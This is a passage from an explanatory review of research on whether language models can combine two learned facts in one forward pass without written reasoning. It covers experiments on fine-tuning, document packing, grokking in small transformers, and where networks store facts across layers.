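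The same reader reran the three-couple variant, and the model scored about 25%, which made him more confident that it was combining facts. But a model that remembered each document perfectly and guessed among its four cities would get the same score. A better check, suggested in the discussion, is to count how often the model names one of the wrong cities from the right document. If it answers "Showing" a quarter of the time and almost never gives the other three, it has linked Russ to his own spouse's birthplace. Even then, it could have linked Russ to the city directly, without going through Hay. To rule that out, an experimenter could teach the model a new birthplace for Hay and see whether the answer about Russ changes.

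### Several documents in one training sequence

Facts from separate documents can also appear together in training, because developers usually join several documents into one long sequence. This wastes less computation than training on short documents one by one. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Prato, Sodhani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this packing helps models answer questions that draw on several articles. "Latent" here means that the model works from memory, but it still writes out the articles it remembers before it answers. The study therefore doesn't measure accuracy without written reasoning, though it does show how models learn related facts.

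The team continued pretraining three small models on Wikipedia articles from two multi-hop question sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They packed between one and ten articles into each sequence, then trained the models to answer the questions. Packing a moderate number of articles together helped. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 57% with one article per sequence to 68% with six, then fell to 63% with ten. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it rose from 62% with one article to 79% with six.

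Much of this gain probably comes from better recall. With one article per sequence, the same model misremembered the content of 31% of the HotpotQA articles whose titles it had correctly named. That figure was 14% with two articles per sequence and 44% with ten. Prato and colleagues suggest that in large packs the model's memories of different articles become entangled.

Packing helped only under certain conditions. Packing two articles together improved Gemma 2 2B's accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points, but the gain fell to between 0 and 3 points when the team stopped the model from attending across article boundaries. The articles also had to be paired differently on each pass through the data. Accuracy was 64% with reshuffled pairs, 59% without packing, and 57% when the same two articles stayed together in the same order throughout training. Training repeatedly on the same pair may teach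 a model to recall one article only when the other is present.

The team drew the companion articles from the list attached to each question, not at random. Each list mixes the needed articles with irrelevant ones on similar topics. If a list has ten articles and the team packs them in pairs, two particular articles are paired in about one pass out of nine. The gain may come from those pairings or just from each article appearing alongside different ones, and the experiments don't separate these explanations.

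### Both facts in the prompt

Balesni and colleagues also tested Llama without any fine-tuning. They put the facts about eleven couples in the prompt in random order and asked about one of them. With only one couple, the model could have answered correctly by repeating the only city in the prompt, but with eleven, a random guess among the cities is right only 9% of the time. They count this setting as a success for latent composition too.

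The task is easier when both facts are in the prompt because the model can look them up with attention, one of the two main parts of a transformer layer. Attention brings in information from earlier words as the model processes each word. The other part, called an MLP, transforms the result at each position separately, and researchers think that much of a model's factual recall happens there. With both facts in the prompt, attention in one layer can retrieve Hay from "Russ calls Hay their spouse", and attention in a later layer can retrieve the city from "Hay entered the world in Showing".

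The model still has to take two steps in the right order, so success here means that it can chain two lookups in a single forward pass. Because neither lookup involves stored knowledge, the result is weak evidence about combining facts that the model must recall from training. It does apply when a user or a document has just supplied both facts.

### One invented fact and one real one

The best evidence for latent composition comes from questions that mix an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues made 17 datasets, each linking about 20 invented people to real things such as programming languages or countries. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts alone, with no two-hop examples, and then asked questions such as "Consider the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. What is its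 release year?" To answer, the model has to combine the new fact about Nadia with Scala's release year, which it learned in pretraining.

Across 63 question types, the model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the real facts about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly when it had to answer immediately, and its loss was well below the shuffled baseline.

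A model that always combined the facts it knew would score about 64% (0.99 × 0.65), so Llama's 20% was a little under a third of that. If Llama answered correctly only when it knew both facts, its compositionality gap was about 69%. Its accuracy also differed substantially with the type of bridge entity and the type of answer.

Shortcuts are a poor explanation for the correct answers, because Nadia is linked to Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, only through Scala. She is invented, so the model can't have seen her name next to his. The fine-tuning data mention Scala but not Odersky, and the two-hop question mentions neither. The shuffled baseline controls for the model guessing well-known programmers.

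In some of the other datasets, people's names may leak a little information about the answers. The paper gives Finland as an example of a country of birth right after naming Nadia, and her surname, Virtanen, is very common in Finland. A model asked for the capital of her country of birth might guess "Helsinki" from the name alone. But a surname gives no clue to a favorite programming language, so this could explain only a few of the results.

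The mixed experiment differed from the one on Russ and Hay in several incidental ways, including a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), more passes through the data and no paraphrases. In the experimenters' preliminary tests, none of these explained the difference in results. The remaining difference is that, in the mixed experiment, the model already knew the bridge entity and the fact that follows from it.

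One possible cause of the remaining failures is that a model may be able to recall a real fact without being able to use it for anything else. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls such facts "inert" and contrasts them with "active" facts, which support further inferences. The paper teaches models new facts, such as a link between Paris and a crab, and tests whether they extend them to cases like Munich. Success depended more on whether a linear formula could read the old fact off the model's internal numbers before fine-tuning than on whether the model could recall it. The result may not apply to two-hop questions, because the inferences tested rely on statistical patterns. If it does, some of the facts Llama recalled about Scala were never usable, and 64% overestimates what it could have achieved.

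### Where the network has to store the new fact

In the tests with Nadia, the invented fact always came first in the chain. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) tested invented facts in both positions, using OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. The design of the mixed experiment came from this earlier work.

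In one dataset, the model learned facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and had to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". It had already learned that people in Tokyo speak Japanese, so it had to use the new fact for the first lookup. In the other dataset, it learned facts such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and had to name the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple. It had already learned where the temple is, so it had to use the new fact for the second lookup. Each dataset had 20 invented people and 20 real cities.

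The team counted how many of the 20 possible answers in each dataset the model rated more probable than the correct one, and did not report accuracy. A score of 0 is perfect, and guessing averages about 9.5. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average score was 0.00 for the languages and 1.80 for the mayors, so the model could use a new fact in either position, but more reliably in the first.

These scores are more lenient than accuracy because the ranking covers only the 20 answers in the dataset. A model that would name London's real mayor could still get a perfect score of 0 by ranking the correct invented name above the other 19. The test is also narrow, as Balesni and colleagues point out, because every question links facts through a city. This narrowness may partly explain why the scores look so much better than Llama's 20% across 17 kinds of fact.

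Feng and colleagues froze some layers during fine-tuning to find out where the network needs to store a new fact. The table shows average scores on the two-hop questions, and lower scores are better.

| Layers frozen | New fact needed first (language) | New fact needed second (mayor) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

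The model still recalled the new facts perfectly when either the first 24 layers or the last 8 were frozen. But with the first 24 frozen, it could hardly use those facts for the first lookup, and with the last 8 frozen, it could hardly use them for the second. This fits how the layers run, once each and in order, so the network has to retrieve the city before it reaches the layers that hold the second fact.

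Ordinary fine-tuning gives the model no information about how a fact will be used later, so the network stores it in many layers. When the team fine-tuned the whole network and then restored the first 24 layers, recall of where people live got much worse (from 0.00 to 5.10, where lower is better), while restoring the last 8 did no harm. Fine-tuning therefore seems to put more of a fact in the earlier layers, which may be why new facts work better in the first position. Preventing the model from using the earlier layers improved its score on the mayors from 1.80 to 0.50.

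Feng and colleagues found the same division by measuring how much each changed part of the network contributed to the answers. The network retrieved John Doe's city in the early and middle layers while it processed his name, and it looked up the language in the late layers at the last word of the prompt. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also found that models retrieve fine-tuned facts in two places, at the name and at the final position, just before the answer. Its experiments copied selected parameters from a fine-tuned model into the original one. Sometimes either place was enough, and sometimes the model needed both.

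These findings weaken one piece of evidence from the fully invented case. When Balesni and colleagues forced Llama to store each marriage in earlier layers than the birthplace, they put the birthplaces in layers 12 to 24 of 32. In OLMo, a new fact stored only in the first 24 layers was nearly useless for the second lookup. If Llama is similar, they stored the birthplaces too early, and their failure doesn't rule out that storing them later would have helped.

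### Why the order of training matters

To work out which language is spoken where John Doe lives, a model must store "John Doe lives in Tokyo" in the right layers, and its other layers must already be able to turn a retrieved city into a language. Feng and colleagues propose that models learn this ability in pretraining, when they are trained on a consequence of a fact they have already learned. For example, a model that has learned where someone lives may then be trained on a sentence giving the language spoken in that person's city. It can memorize the sentence, or it can learn to retrieve the city and look up its language, which will also work for other people. If the consequence comes before the fact, there is no stored city to retrieve, so the model can only memorize the sentence.

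To test this, the team invented two relations. Each person "daxes" a city and "wugs" an animal, and the city determines the animal, so everyone who daxes Tokyo wugs the tiger. They trained OLMo on both kinds of statement for 80 people, with either all the cities first, all the animals first, or the two mixed. Then they trained it on only the cities of 20 new people and tested whether it could predict their animals.

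In all three orders, the model learned the statements about the original 80 people. It did much better on the new people when the cities came first or the statements were mixed than when the animals came first. It still improved a little when the animals came first, which the explanation doesn't predict. Feng and colleagues suspect another mechanism that they haven't identified.

The second link in this chain was invented, and no training sentence stated it. The model had to infer that Tokyo goes with the tiger from people who daxed Tokyo and wugged the tiger. With 80 people and 20 cities, each city had about four such people. In the experiment on Russ and Hay, by contrast, each spouse was new to the model and was the bridge for only one person.

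A further experiment tested whether the model had learned a general skill or only memorized answers. The team trained a model on people's cities and then on their animals, and recorded how its parameters changed in the second stage. They added this change to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The copy would give each person's original animal if the change contained only memorized answers, but the animal matching the new city if it contained a way to get from a city to its animal.

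The copy mostly gave the matching animal, and its average score on the new animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, the team trained another model on the animals without first teaching it the cities. Transferring that model's change improved the score only to 8.38. The original change also carried over some of the old animals, with an average score of 3.30, so the model had learned both the general step and some individual answers.

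Feng and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B and found the same effects, but weaker. New facts were harder to use for the second lookup. The transferred changes also brought more of the old answers with them, which suggests that these models memorized more.

The results depended heavily on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.00001, OLMo learned the new facts as well as it did at 0.000003 but did significantly worse on the two-hop questions built on them. An experimenter who tried only the higher rate, and judged whether training had worked by testing only the single facts, could easily conclude that the model cannot combine facts at all.

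## What must training contain for latent composition to appear?

To find out which training data teaches a model to combine facts, several groups have trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, which let them control everything in the data. These models learned to answer two-hop questions without written reasoning, but generally only about facts that had also appeared in two-hop training examples. If a fact had appeared only on its own, the model could usually state it but not combine it with another, especially when it was the second fact in the chain.

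### In-distribution and out-of-distribution facts

Most of the later studies build on a design by Wang, Yue and colleagues (*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, 2024). They invented 2,000 entities and gave each 20 random relations to other entities, for a total of 40,000 one-hop facts. The training data included every fact as a single statement, but the two-hop training examples used only 95% of the facts.

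A one-hop fact is in-distribution if it also appeared inside two-hop training examples, and out-of-distribution if it appeared only on its own. In the experiment on Russ and Hay, the facts about the 450 couples with solved two-hop questions were in-distribution, and the facts about the 243 held-out couples were out-of-distribution. Wang and his co-authors tested the model on new pairings of in-distribution facts and on pairings of out-of-distribution facts, which were the remaining 5%.

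Their eight-layer network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, it had answered at most 9.2% of the new in-distribution questions correctly. Accuracy on these questions approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this long delay between memorizing and generalizing grokking. On the out-of-distribution questions, the network still scored zero after two million steps.

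Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each solution has to store. In this run, training contained about 274,000 two-hop examples, or 7.2 for every in-distribution fact. A network that memorizes them has to store 274,000 answers on top of the 40,000 facts. A network that looks up one fact and then the other needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Memorizing is quicker to learn, but training also included weight decay, which steadily pushes parameters toward smaller values and in the long run favors the solution that stores less.

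If this is right, the delay should shrink with more two-hop examples per fact or stronger weight decay, and the team found both effects. With 18 examples per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding entities while keeping the ratio of examples to facts constant did not have this effect, so the ratio mattered more than the amount of data.

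The Russ and Hay data had a ratio of only 0.5, because each couple supplies two facts and one two-hop question. A higher ratio might have taught the models to combine in-distribution facts, but it probably would not have helped with the held-out couples, since out-of-distribution accuracy stayed at zero at every ratio Wang et al. tried.

The same kind of network succeeded on out-of-distribution facts when it had to compare two entities, for example to say which of two people is older. It can look up both ages in the same layers, so one stored copy of each fact is enough. To find where Russ's spouse was born, it must identify the spouse before it can look up the birthplace. The failure is therefore specific to chains, where one lookup depends on the result of another.

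### The second fact needs its own examples

Both facts in Wang's out-of-distribution questions came from the 5%, so the test could not show which of them caused the failure. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the first and second facts separately. Their network first memorized its training data and then learned to combine in-distribution facts, as Wang's had. After still more training, it could also combine an out-of-distribution first fact with an in-distribution second fact. It never succeeded when the second fact was out-of-distribution.

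In another test, they removed certain facts from the second position in all two-hop training examples but let them appear in the first. In the earlier example, the network might practice questions that start from Hay's birthplace and ask something about that city, but never a question that ends with Hay's birthplace. It then failed on every kind of new question that needed one of these facts second, but did no worse on other questions. In general, the more often a fact had appeared second in training, the sooner the network could use it there in new questions.

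Surprisingly, a network trained only on two-hop questions, without the single facts, still learned to answer new ones, though adding the single facts made it learn much sooner. Training on a few questions about other people married to Hay thus seems to help the network answer the question about Russ more than a thousand repetitions of "Hay was born in Showing" do.

The success with out-of-distribution first facts appeared when 80% of the facts were in-distribution, but not when 50% or 30% were. It also disappeared when Ye and colleagues removed the single statements of the in-distribution facts. They attribute the success to an accident of word order. A single statement and a two-hop question are identical up to the words "Russ's spouse", so training on one also affects how the network processes the other. The second fact has no such overlap, because the word "Hay" doesn't appear in the question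 about Russ.

This asymmetry matches part of the evidence from pretrained models. Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine the invented fact that Nadia's favorite language is Scala with the year Scala was released, and in that case the new fact came first. Pretraining probably included many texts in which predicting a fact about Scala required identifying it from a description.

### Counting copies by counting parameters

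If a fact needs separate practice in the second position, the network may be storing it a second time in later layers. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* tests this by measuring how large a network must be to answer the questions, without looking inside it.

Earlier work found that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits of facts per parameter. Naming one of *N* people takes log₂ *N* bits, so with 1,000 people a fact such as "Bob's mother is Mary" takes about 10 bits. In this experiment, each person had 17 relations to other people, such as mother or boss. The table shows how much a network would need to store under three possible methods, where *R* is the number of relations. For simplicity, it leaves out the names and the few other attributes in the data.

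| Method | Bits needed | 1,000 people, 17 relations | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize every two-hop answer | *N* × *R*² × log₂ *N* | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |
| Store each fact twice, in earlier and later layers | 2 × *N* × *R* × log₂ *N* | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Store each fact once and use it for both lookups | *N* × *R* × log₂ *N* | 170,000 | 85,000 |

An ordinary transformer should not be able to use the cheapest method in one forward pass, because it uses each layer only once.

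The experimenters trained networks of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on between 1,000 and 250,000 invented people. They calculated from the loss how many bits each network had stored. The result depends on how they assume the network produces its answers, because the same answers represent more bits if the network memorized them one by one than if it derived them from a small set of facts. If the assumption is right, networks near their limit should hold about 2 bits per parameter. If the networks store every fact twice, a calculation that counts one copy would give about half that.

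The results best fit the hypothesis that the networks stored each fact twice. But when the networks could write out the intermediate person, they did better than their size would allow if each fact were stored twice, and came close to the limit for storing each fact once. This is expected if writing "Mary" lets the network reuse the same stored facts on the next pass.

The method is crude. On simple one-hop questions, the networks in this series stored about 1.6 bits per parameter rather than 2, and the two-hop measurements followed curves rather than a straight line. The experimenters also trained probes, simple classifiers used to identify the intermediate person from the network's internal numbers, but found no clear difference between networks that combined facts and networks that memorized answers. They say the fit is not conclusive, though it supports two copies better than either alternative.

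Their tests on held-out questions are stronger evidence. They removed particular people, relations or person-relation pairs from one position in the two-hop training questions, but kept every fact as a one-hop question. Without written steps, the networks failed in all of these cases, including when the unpracticed fact came first, so the exception that Ye and his co-authors found did not appear. The networks succeeded only when the held-out items were complete questions whose two parts had each appeared in the same position in other two-hop training questions.

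With written steps, the networks always handled an unpracticed second fact and never handled a person who was new to the first position. Other results varied from run to run. When Wang and his co-authors gave the lower and upper halves of their network the same parameters, so that both halves had the same facts, the network slowly began to answer out-of-distribution questions.

A network can also get stuck on the method that uses the most capacity. When the experimenters reduced the number of relations from 17 to 4, some small networks memorized two-hop answers one at a time and barely learned the one-hop facts. Training contained ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question, and with only four relations there were few enough two-hop answers that memorizing them reduced the loss fastest. Once those answers had filled the network, it could not learn the one-hop facts without losing some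 of the memorized answers. These networks could not answer any held-out question, although they had room for a better method.

### Longer chains

The training data a network needs rises steeply when it must chain three or four facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, which has 12 layers, on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" One dataset had 250 people and 10 relations, and the other had 500 people and 20 relations. Each training set contained all the individual facts and a random selection of the possible questions, and the test used other questions from the same pool.

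The table gives the smallest tested number of training questions with which the network got more than 80% of the test questions right. The percentages give that number as a share of the pool.

| Facts in the chain | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4,000 (80%) | 20,000 (50%) |
| Three | 20,000 (40%) | 200,000 (25%) |
| Four | 80,000 (16%) | 2,000,000 (12.5%) |

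In the larger set, each additional fact in the chain multiplied the number of training questions needed by ten. With a million four-hop questions, the network got only 6.3% right, and with two million it got 100%. The paper describes the growth as exponential, but the exact rate is uncertain because the experiment covered only three chain lengths and did not test fewer questions for the two-hop case. The share of the pool needed for training fell as the chains got longer, because the pool grew even faster. This is some evidence that the network learned a procedure and did not just memorize answers.

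In the two-hop case with 500 people, each fact that could come second appeared in about ten training questions on average. The networks were therefore combining in-distribution facts, as Wang's and Ye's networks had also done. Yao and his co-authors did not test facts that were absent from the training questions.

The amount of training data needed depends mostly on the number of possible combinations of relations, which is 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four when there are 20 relations. To test this, the team fixed the first two relations in the four-hop questions and varied only the last two. The network still had to chain four facts, but 20,000 questions were now enough.

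More steps also require more layers, roughly one for each additional fact in a preliminary experiment on the smaller set. A two-layer network got 31% of two-hop questions right and a three-layer network 96%. Accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 55% with three layers to 100% with four, and accuracy on four-hop questions rose from 83% with four layers to 95% with five.

Yao and colleagues also prove that depth must grow in proportion to the length of the chain, under certain conditions. In their questions the relations come before the person's name, and a transformer reads from left to right, so what it computes at the words "teacher of the instructor of" cannot depend on Jennifer. When it reaches her name, it needs a description of what the whole chain of relations does to any person. The number of different things that a chain of *k* relations can do may grow exponentially with *k*,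 so this description may need a number of bits proportional to *k*. Each layer can pass on only a limited number of bits, which gives

*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

where *L* is the number of layers, *p* the bits per stored number, *d* the count of numbers that represent each token, and *H* the number of attention heads, the units that fetch information from earlier words. The proof assumes that where these heads look does not depend on the person in the question, and it covers the worst case, because some sets of relations allow shortcuts.

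The formula is of little use for networks of realistic size. GPT-2 small has *d* = 768 and *H* = 12, so with 16-bit numbers the denominator is about 1.2 million. The theorem would then require a second layer only for chains of more than a million facts. The practical evidence that depth matters comes from the experiment with two to five layers.

Training on easier questions first reduced the amount of data needed. When the network started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, it needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Including the 132,000 easier questions, the total was about an eighth of the original requirement. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start left the requirement at two million, so the benefit came from the order. Feng and his co-authors also found an effect of order, with their model generalizing better when it learned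 facts before their consequences.

### A hundred thousand biographies

Many of these experiments use arbitrary symbols or a single sentence template, but Karmim and colleagues used something closer to ordinary text. They invented 100,000 people with the same six kinds of facts as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. They also gave each person one friend and one enemy, who could be the bridge entity in a question such as "When was Marcus Halloway's friend born?"

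The team pretrained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on five differently worded biographies of each person. For half of the people, the exposed group, most versions of the experiment added text that combined two facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The other half, the held-out group, appeared only in the biographies. Each person's friends and enemies came from the same half as that person, so no combined statement involved anyone in the held-out group.

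After pretraining, the team fine-tuned the network on questions about three quarters of the exposed group, then tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group. When pretraining contained no combined text, the network correctly answered 97% of one-hop questions about held-out people and about 1% of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning raised two-hop accuracy to 8% for exposed people but did not improve it for held-out people.

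These figures come from fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small number of additional parameters. When the whole network was fine-tuned instead, the model answered 99% of the two-hop questions about the exposed group but forgot nearly everything about the held-out people, and its one-hop accuracy on them fell to 1%.

The nine kinds of added text differed in format and in whether they named the bridge entity. Some were sentences, and others were structured records, which list a person, a relation and a value between special markers. For example, the sentence "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" names the bridge entity, Delia Crane. The table shows accuracy in percent.

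| Added pretraining text | Exposed, one-hop | Exposed, two-hop | Held-out, one-hop | Held-out, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as records | 97 | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Sentences without the bridge | 83 | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Sentences with the bridge | 96 | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Records without the bridge | 96 | 71 | 40 | 1 |
| Records with the bridge | 97 | 2 | 37 | 2 |
| Records, both versions | 98 | 69 | 48 | 1 |
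| Sentences, both versions | 89 | 68 | 79 | 1 |
| Sentences and records, both versions | 99 | 76 | 82 | 1 |
| All formats | 98 | 71 | 80 | 1 |

No format raised two-hop accuracy for the held-out group above 2%. One-hop accuracy for this group fell in most conditions, to as low as 37%, probably because the added text took up 70% of each training batch and left less room for the biographies. Missing facts do not explain the two-hop failure, because even on questions whose two component facts the network had answered correctly, accuracy for held-out people was zero in every condition.

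Text that names the bridge entity did not help on its own. The network scored 2% even on the two-hop questions included in its fine-tuning. After "Delia Crane was born in", the network can predict Ashford from her name, as it can in her biography, so the sentence probably gives it no practice in getting to Ashford from Marcus alone. This is hard to reconcile with the result of Balesni et al., whose Llama model did improve when trained on documents that stated a marriage and then the spouse's birthplace. Llama was much larger and had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text, which may explain the difference.

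Karmim and colleagues suggest that naming the bridge becomes useful when combined with text that omits it. The evidence is mixed. Adding the bridge raised accuracy from 54% to 68% for sentences but made no real difference for records. When they repeated the experiment with a Llama-like architecture, adding the bridge lowered accuracy for sentences from 69% to 58%. The rest of the pattern held, with accuracy of up to 78% for exposed people and no more than 2% for held-out people.

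The 76% for exposed people may measure recall rather than composition. The added text covered the whole exposed group, including the people in the test, and sentences like "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" state the answer to the test question. The network could have memorized these sentences and recalled them when the question came in a new form.

The conditional figures support the same conclusion. The best network answered 76% of all two-hop questions correctly, but only 60% of those for which it knew both component facts. A network that combined facts should do better when it knows both. All six formats that worked show this drop, though the two sets of figures may come from slightly different runs. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% to 2% throughout. The paper suggests that the added text may create "entity-specific associations rather than a reusable composition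 logic".

The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the network could not combine facts about held-out people, but only weak evidence that it learned to combine facts about exposed people. Because each person's friend was always in the same group, the experiment also can't show whether the network would have done better on a held-out person with an exposed friend, as Ye's results might suggest.

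### Do small networks tell us anything about large ones?

These results do not seem to depend on one setup. Models fail on out-of-distribution facts whether the training data uses symbols, templates or varied biographies. Wang et al. got the same results with larger networks and with entities whose names took two tokens. Yao et al. found similar data requirements in a pretrained GPT-2 and in networks of up to 770 million parameters. Wang et al. argue that solid conclusions from an artificial setting are more valuable than claims about real models whose training data nobody controls.

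Karmim and his co-authors answer the objection about size by arguing that models fail on the held-out people because the training text lacks a necessary signal, which more parameters cannot supply. They also point to the compositionality gap in GPT-3 and to their own baseline, which stayed near zero from 124 million to 774 million parameters.

This reply has two weaknesses. GPT-3 failed only partially, on real facts whose exposure in training was unknown, so its gap cannot show that large models fail completely on unexposed facts. The argument also depends on a large model's training text lacking the signal. But ordinary documents often mention a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's home town within a few paragraphs, and they refer to well-known people and places in many indirect ways. Karmim and his co-authors concede that related facts in long natural texts might have the same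 effect as their added sentences, and that their experiment cannot show whether this happens. The rule could be correct and still rarely matter for a country or a film star, though it would matter a great deal for someone who appears in two documents.

Some evidence also goes against Ye's rule. Feng et al. taught the pretrained OLMo-7B new facts about mayors, then asked it questions in which the new fact came second in the chain, where the model had never seen it. By Ye's rule the model should have done no better than guessing, but it did much better. Although the measure was lenient, the result suggests that a broadly pretrained model can store a new fact where the second lookup will find it, without a training example that puts that particular fact second.

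Ye and his co-authors call their findings "preliminary guidance" because large models have much richer knowledge and may handle it differently. Treating the small-network results as preliminary seems right. They show what a transformer fails to learn when its training data doesn't reward it, and they identify the second fact as the weak point. They tell us much less about how often a large model's training data does provide that reward. Tests on recent commercial models give more direct evidence on this, although those models' training data is unknown.

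## Why does the second lookup fail inside the network?

A network can learn that Hay is Russ's spouse and where Hay was born, yet still fail to answer where Russ's spouse was born. The best-supported explanation is that only the earlier layers learned to look up Hay's birthplace, starting from the word "Hay", and those layers have already run by the time the network identifies Russ's spouse. The evidence for this comes mostly from small networks trained from scratch, and other causes may also contribute in larger models.

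### Are the facts in the wrong layers?

Ordinary fine-tuning does not ensure that the network stores Hay's birthplace in a later layer than the marriage, as the second lookup requires. Balesni and colleagues estimated that if each fact were stored in one of Llama's 32 layers at random, the marriage would come before the birthplace for 48% of the couples. The figure is slightly below half because the lookup also fails when both facts share a layer. A network may store a fact in several places, which would raise the figure. If order were the only problem, the model should have answered roughly half of the two-hop questions, but it scored at chance.

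The estimate assumes that a fact is equally usable in any layer, but Feng's results with OLMo make this doubtful. If fine-tuning puts most birthplaces in layers too early for the second lookup, far fewer than half of the couples would have their facts stored in a usable order.

Balesni and his co-authors also tried to make Llama store the facts in the right order. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and finally all layers on the two-hop questions. They ran this cycle twice, because a model trained on one kind of fact at a time tends to forget the others. For comparison, they put another model through the same stages but trained every layer each time.

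The forced order slightly lowered the loss on the held-out questions, but the loss stayed close to chance and accuracy did not improve. Storing the marriage in earlier layers than the birthplace is therefore not enough, at least when the birthplace is stored at layer 24 or earlier.

### Does the network fail to find the bridge entity?

Ordinary training scores only the final answer, so it gives the network no particular reason to find Hay on the way to Showing. Balesni and his co-authors added a second term to the loss that rewarded the network for representing Hay internally:

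*L* = *L*(answer) + *c* × *L*(bridge)

They applied it to the output of layer 10, at the last token of the phrase describing the spouse. In one version, they decoded the internal state there as if it were the top layer's output, a technique called the logit lens, and penalized the network when "Hay" had a low probability. In the other, they rewarded the network when the state resembled the embedding of "Hay", the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the network. The weight *c* was 0.01 in the first version and 0.1 in the second.

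Neither version raised no-CoT accuracy on the held-out couples. The added loss fell to zero on the training questions, so the network had learned to represent the spouse for couples whose two-hop questions it was trained on. On the held-out couples, the logit-lens loss was near 10, or a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the right name, and the resemblance to the embedding was also close to chance.

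The network had therefore memorized which name to represent for each practiced question. Because it did not represent Hay in the test questions, the experiment cannot show what would happen if it did. Balesni and his co-authors note another limitation: their signal rewarded the network for finding Hay but not for using Hay in a second lookup. A signal that did both would need a more complicated calculation that is hard to run when training is spread over many machines.

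### Hopping too late

With real-world facts, pretrained models often do find the bridge entity. According to Venuto and Venuto's *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), Eden Biran and colleagues found in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) that models identified the bridge entity in early layers but resolved the second fact only in later ones. As the 2024 paper's title suggests, the second lookup might start too late, with too few layers left to complete it.

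Biran's team tested this using back-patching. They took an internal state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer, and let the network continue from there. The model then correctly answered up to 66% of the questions it had previously failed, which shows that the network often had the information it needed.

The success of back-patching has two possible explanations. It gives the network more layers for the second lookup, which would help if that lookup normally starts too late. It also sends the internal state back through the layers that normally do the first lookup. If those layers store Hay's birthplace and the later ones do not, back-patching would help even if the network had plenty of layers left. Writing out the bridge entity has both effects too, because it sends "Hay" back to the bottom layer.

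### A word to say and a word to look up

Balesni and his co-authors suspect that the network represents Hay in two incompatible ways. After "Russ is married to", it needs an internal state that makes "Hay" the likely next word. To complete "Hay was born in", it needs a state from which it can retrieve a birthplace. The two facts appear in separate documents, and neither requires the two states to be alike. In a two-hop question without written steps, the network must use the state from the first task as the input to the second.

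They offered this as speculation. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea on their eight-layer network, using the same kind of data as Wang and his co-authors. A two-hop question consists of three symbols, which in the running example are "Russ", "spouse" and "birthplace". The right answer is "Showing". The network reads from left to right, so it can work out "Hay" at "spouse" and must produce "Showing" at "birthplace".

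Zhang and his co-authors tested all four combinations of in-distribution and out-of-distribution facts. The table compares an ordinary network with one whose upper and lower halves share parameters.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Network with shared halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | 100% | 100% |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | Over 80% | 97% |
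| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Near 0% | 97% |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Near 0% | 84% |

The ordinary network, like Ye's, failed whenever the second fact was out-of-distribution. To find out why, the team first looked for the layer where the network finishes the first lookup. Using the logit lens, they found that Hay had a high probability at "spouse" by layer 5, and that the probability of Showing began to rise at "birthplace" after that layer. They therefore treated the state at "spouse" after layer 5 as the network's representation of Hay.

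The team next tested whether the network represents Hay the same way regardless of which fact led to Hay. Suppose another fact says that Hay is Kim's boss. The team replaced the state the network produced for Russ's spouse with the one it produced for Kim's boss. If the two are interchangeable, the network should still answer "Showing". They also replaced the state at "birthplace" with one from a question with a different answer, so that the network could not rely on an answer already stored there. Replacing Hay's representation with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the network was using it.

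Early in training, the substitution usually failed, so the network still represented Hay differently in each context. Substitutions from in-distribution facts began to work at about the time the network learned to answer new questions made of such facts. Substitutions from out-of-distribution facts began to work later, as the network learned to answer questions in which only the first fact was out-of-distribution. By the end, the network could find Hay from a fact it had never practiced in a two-hop question and represent Hay in a form the later layers could use.

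### What the later layers learn from a single fact

To complete "Hay, birthplace", the network can use its lower layers to look up Showing from the word "Hay". The upper layers then only have to turn an internal representation of Showing into the word. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must do the lookup themselves by combining a representation of Hay with "birthplace". Training on Hay's birthplace as a single fact never requires them to do this.

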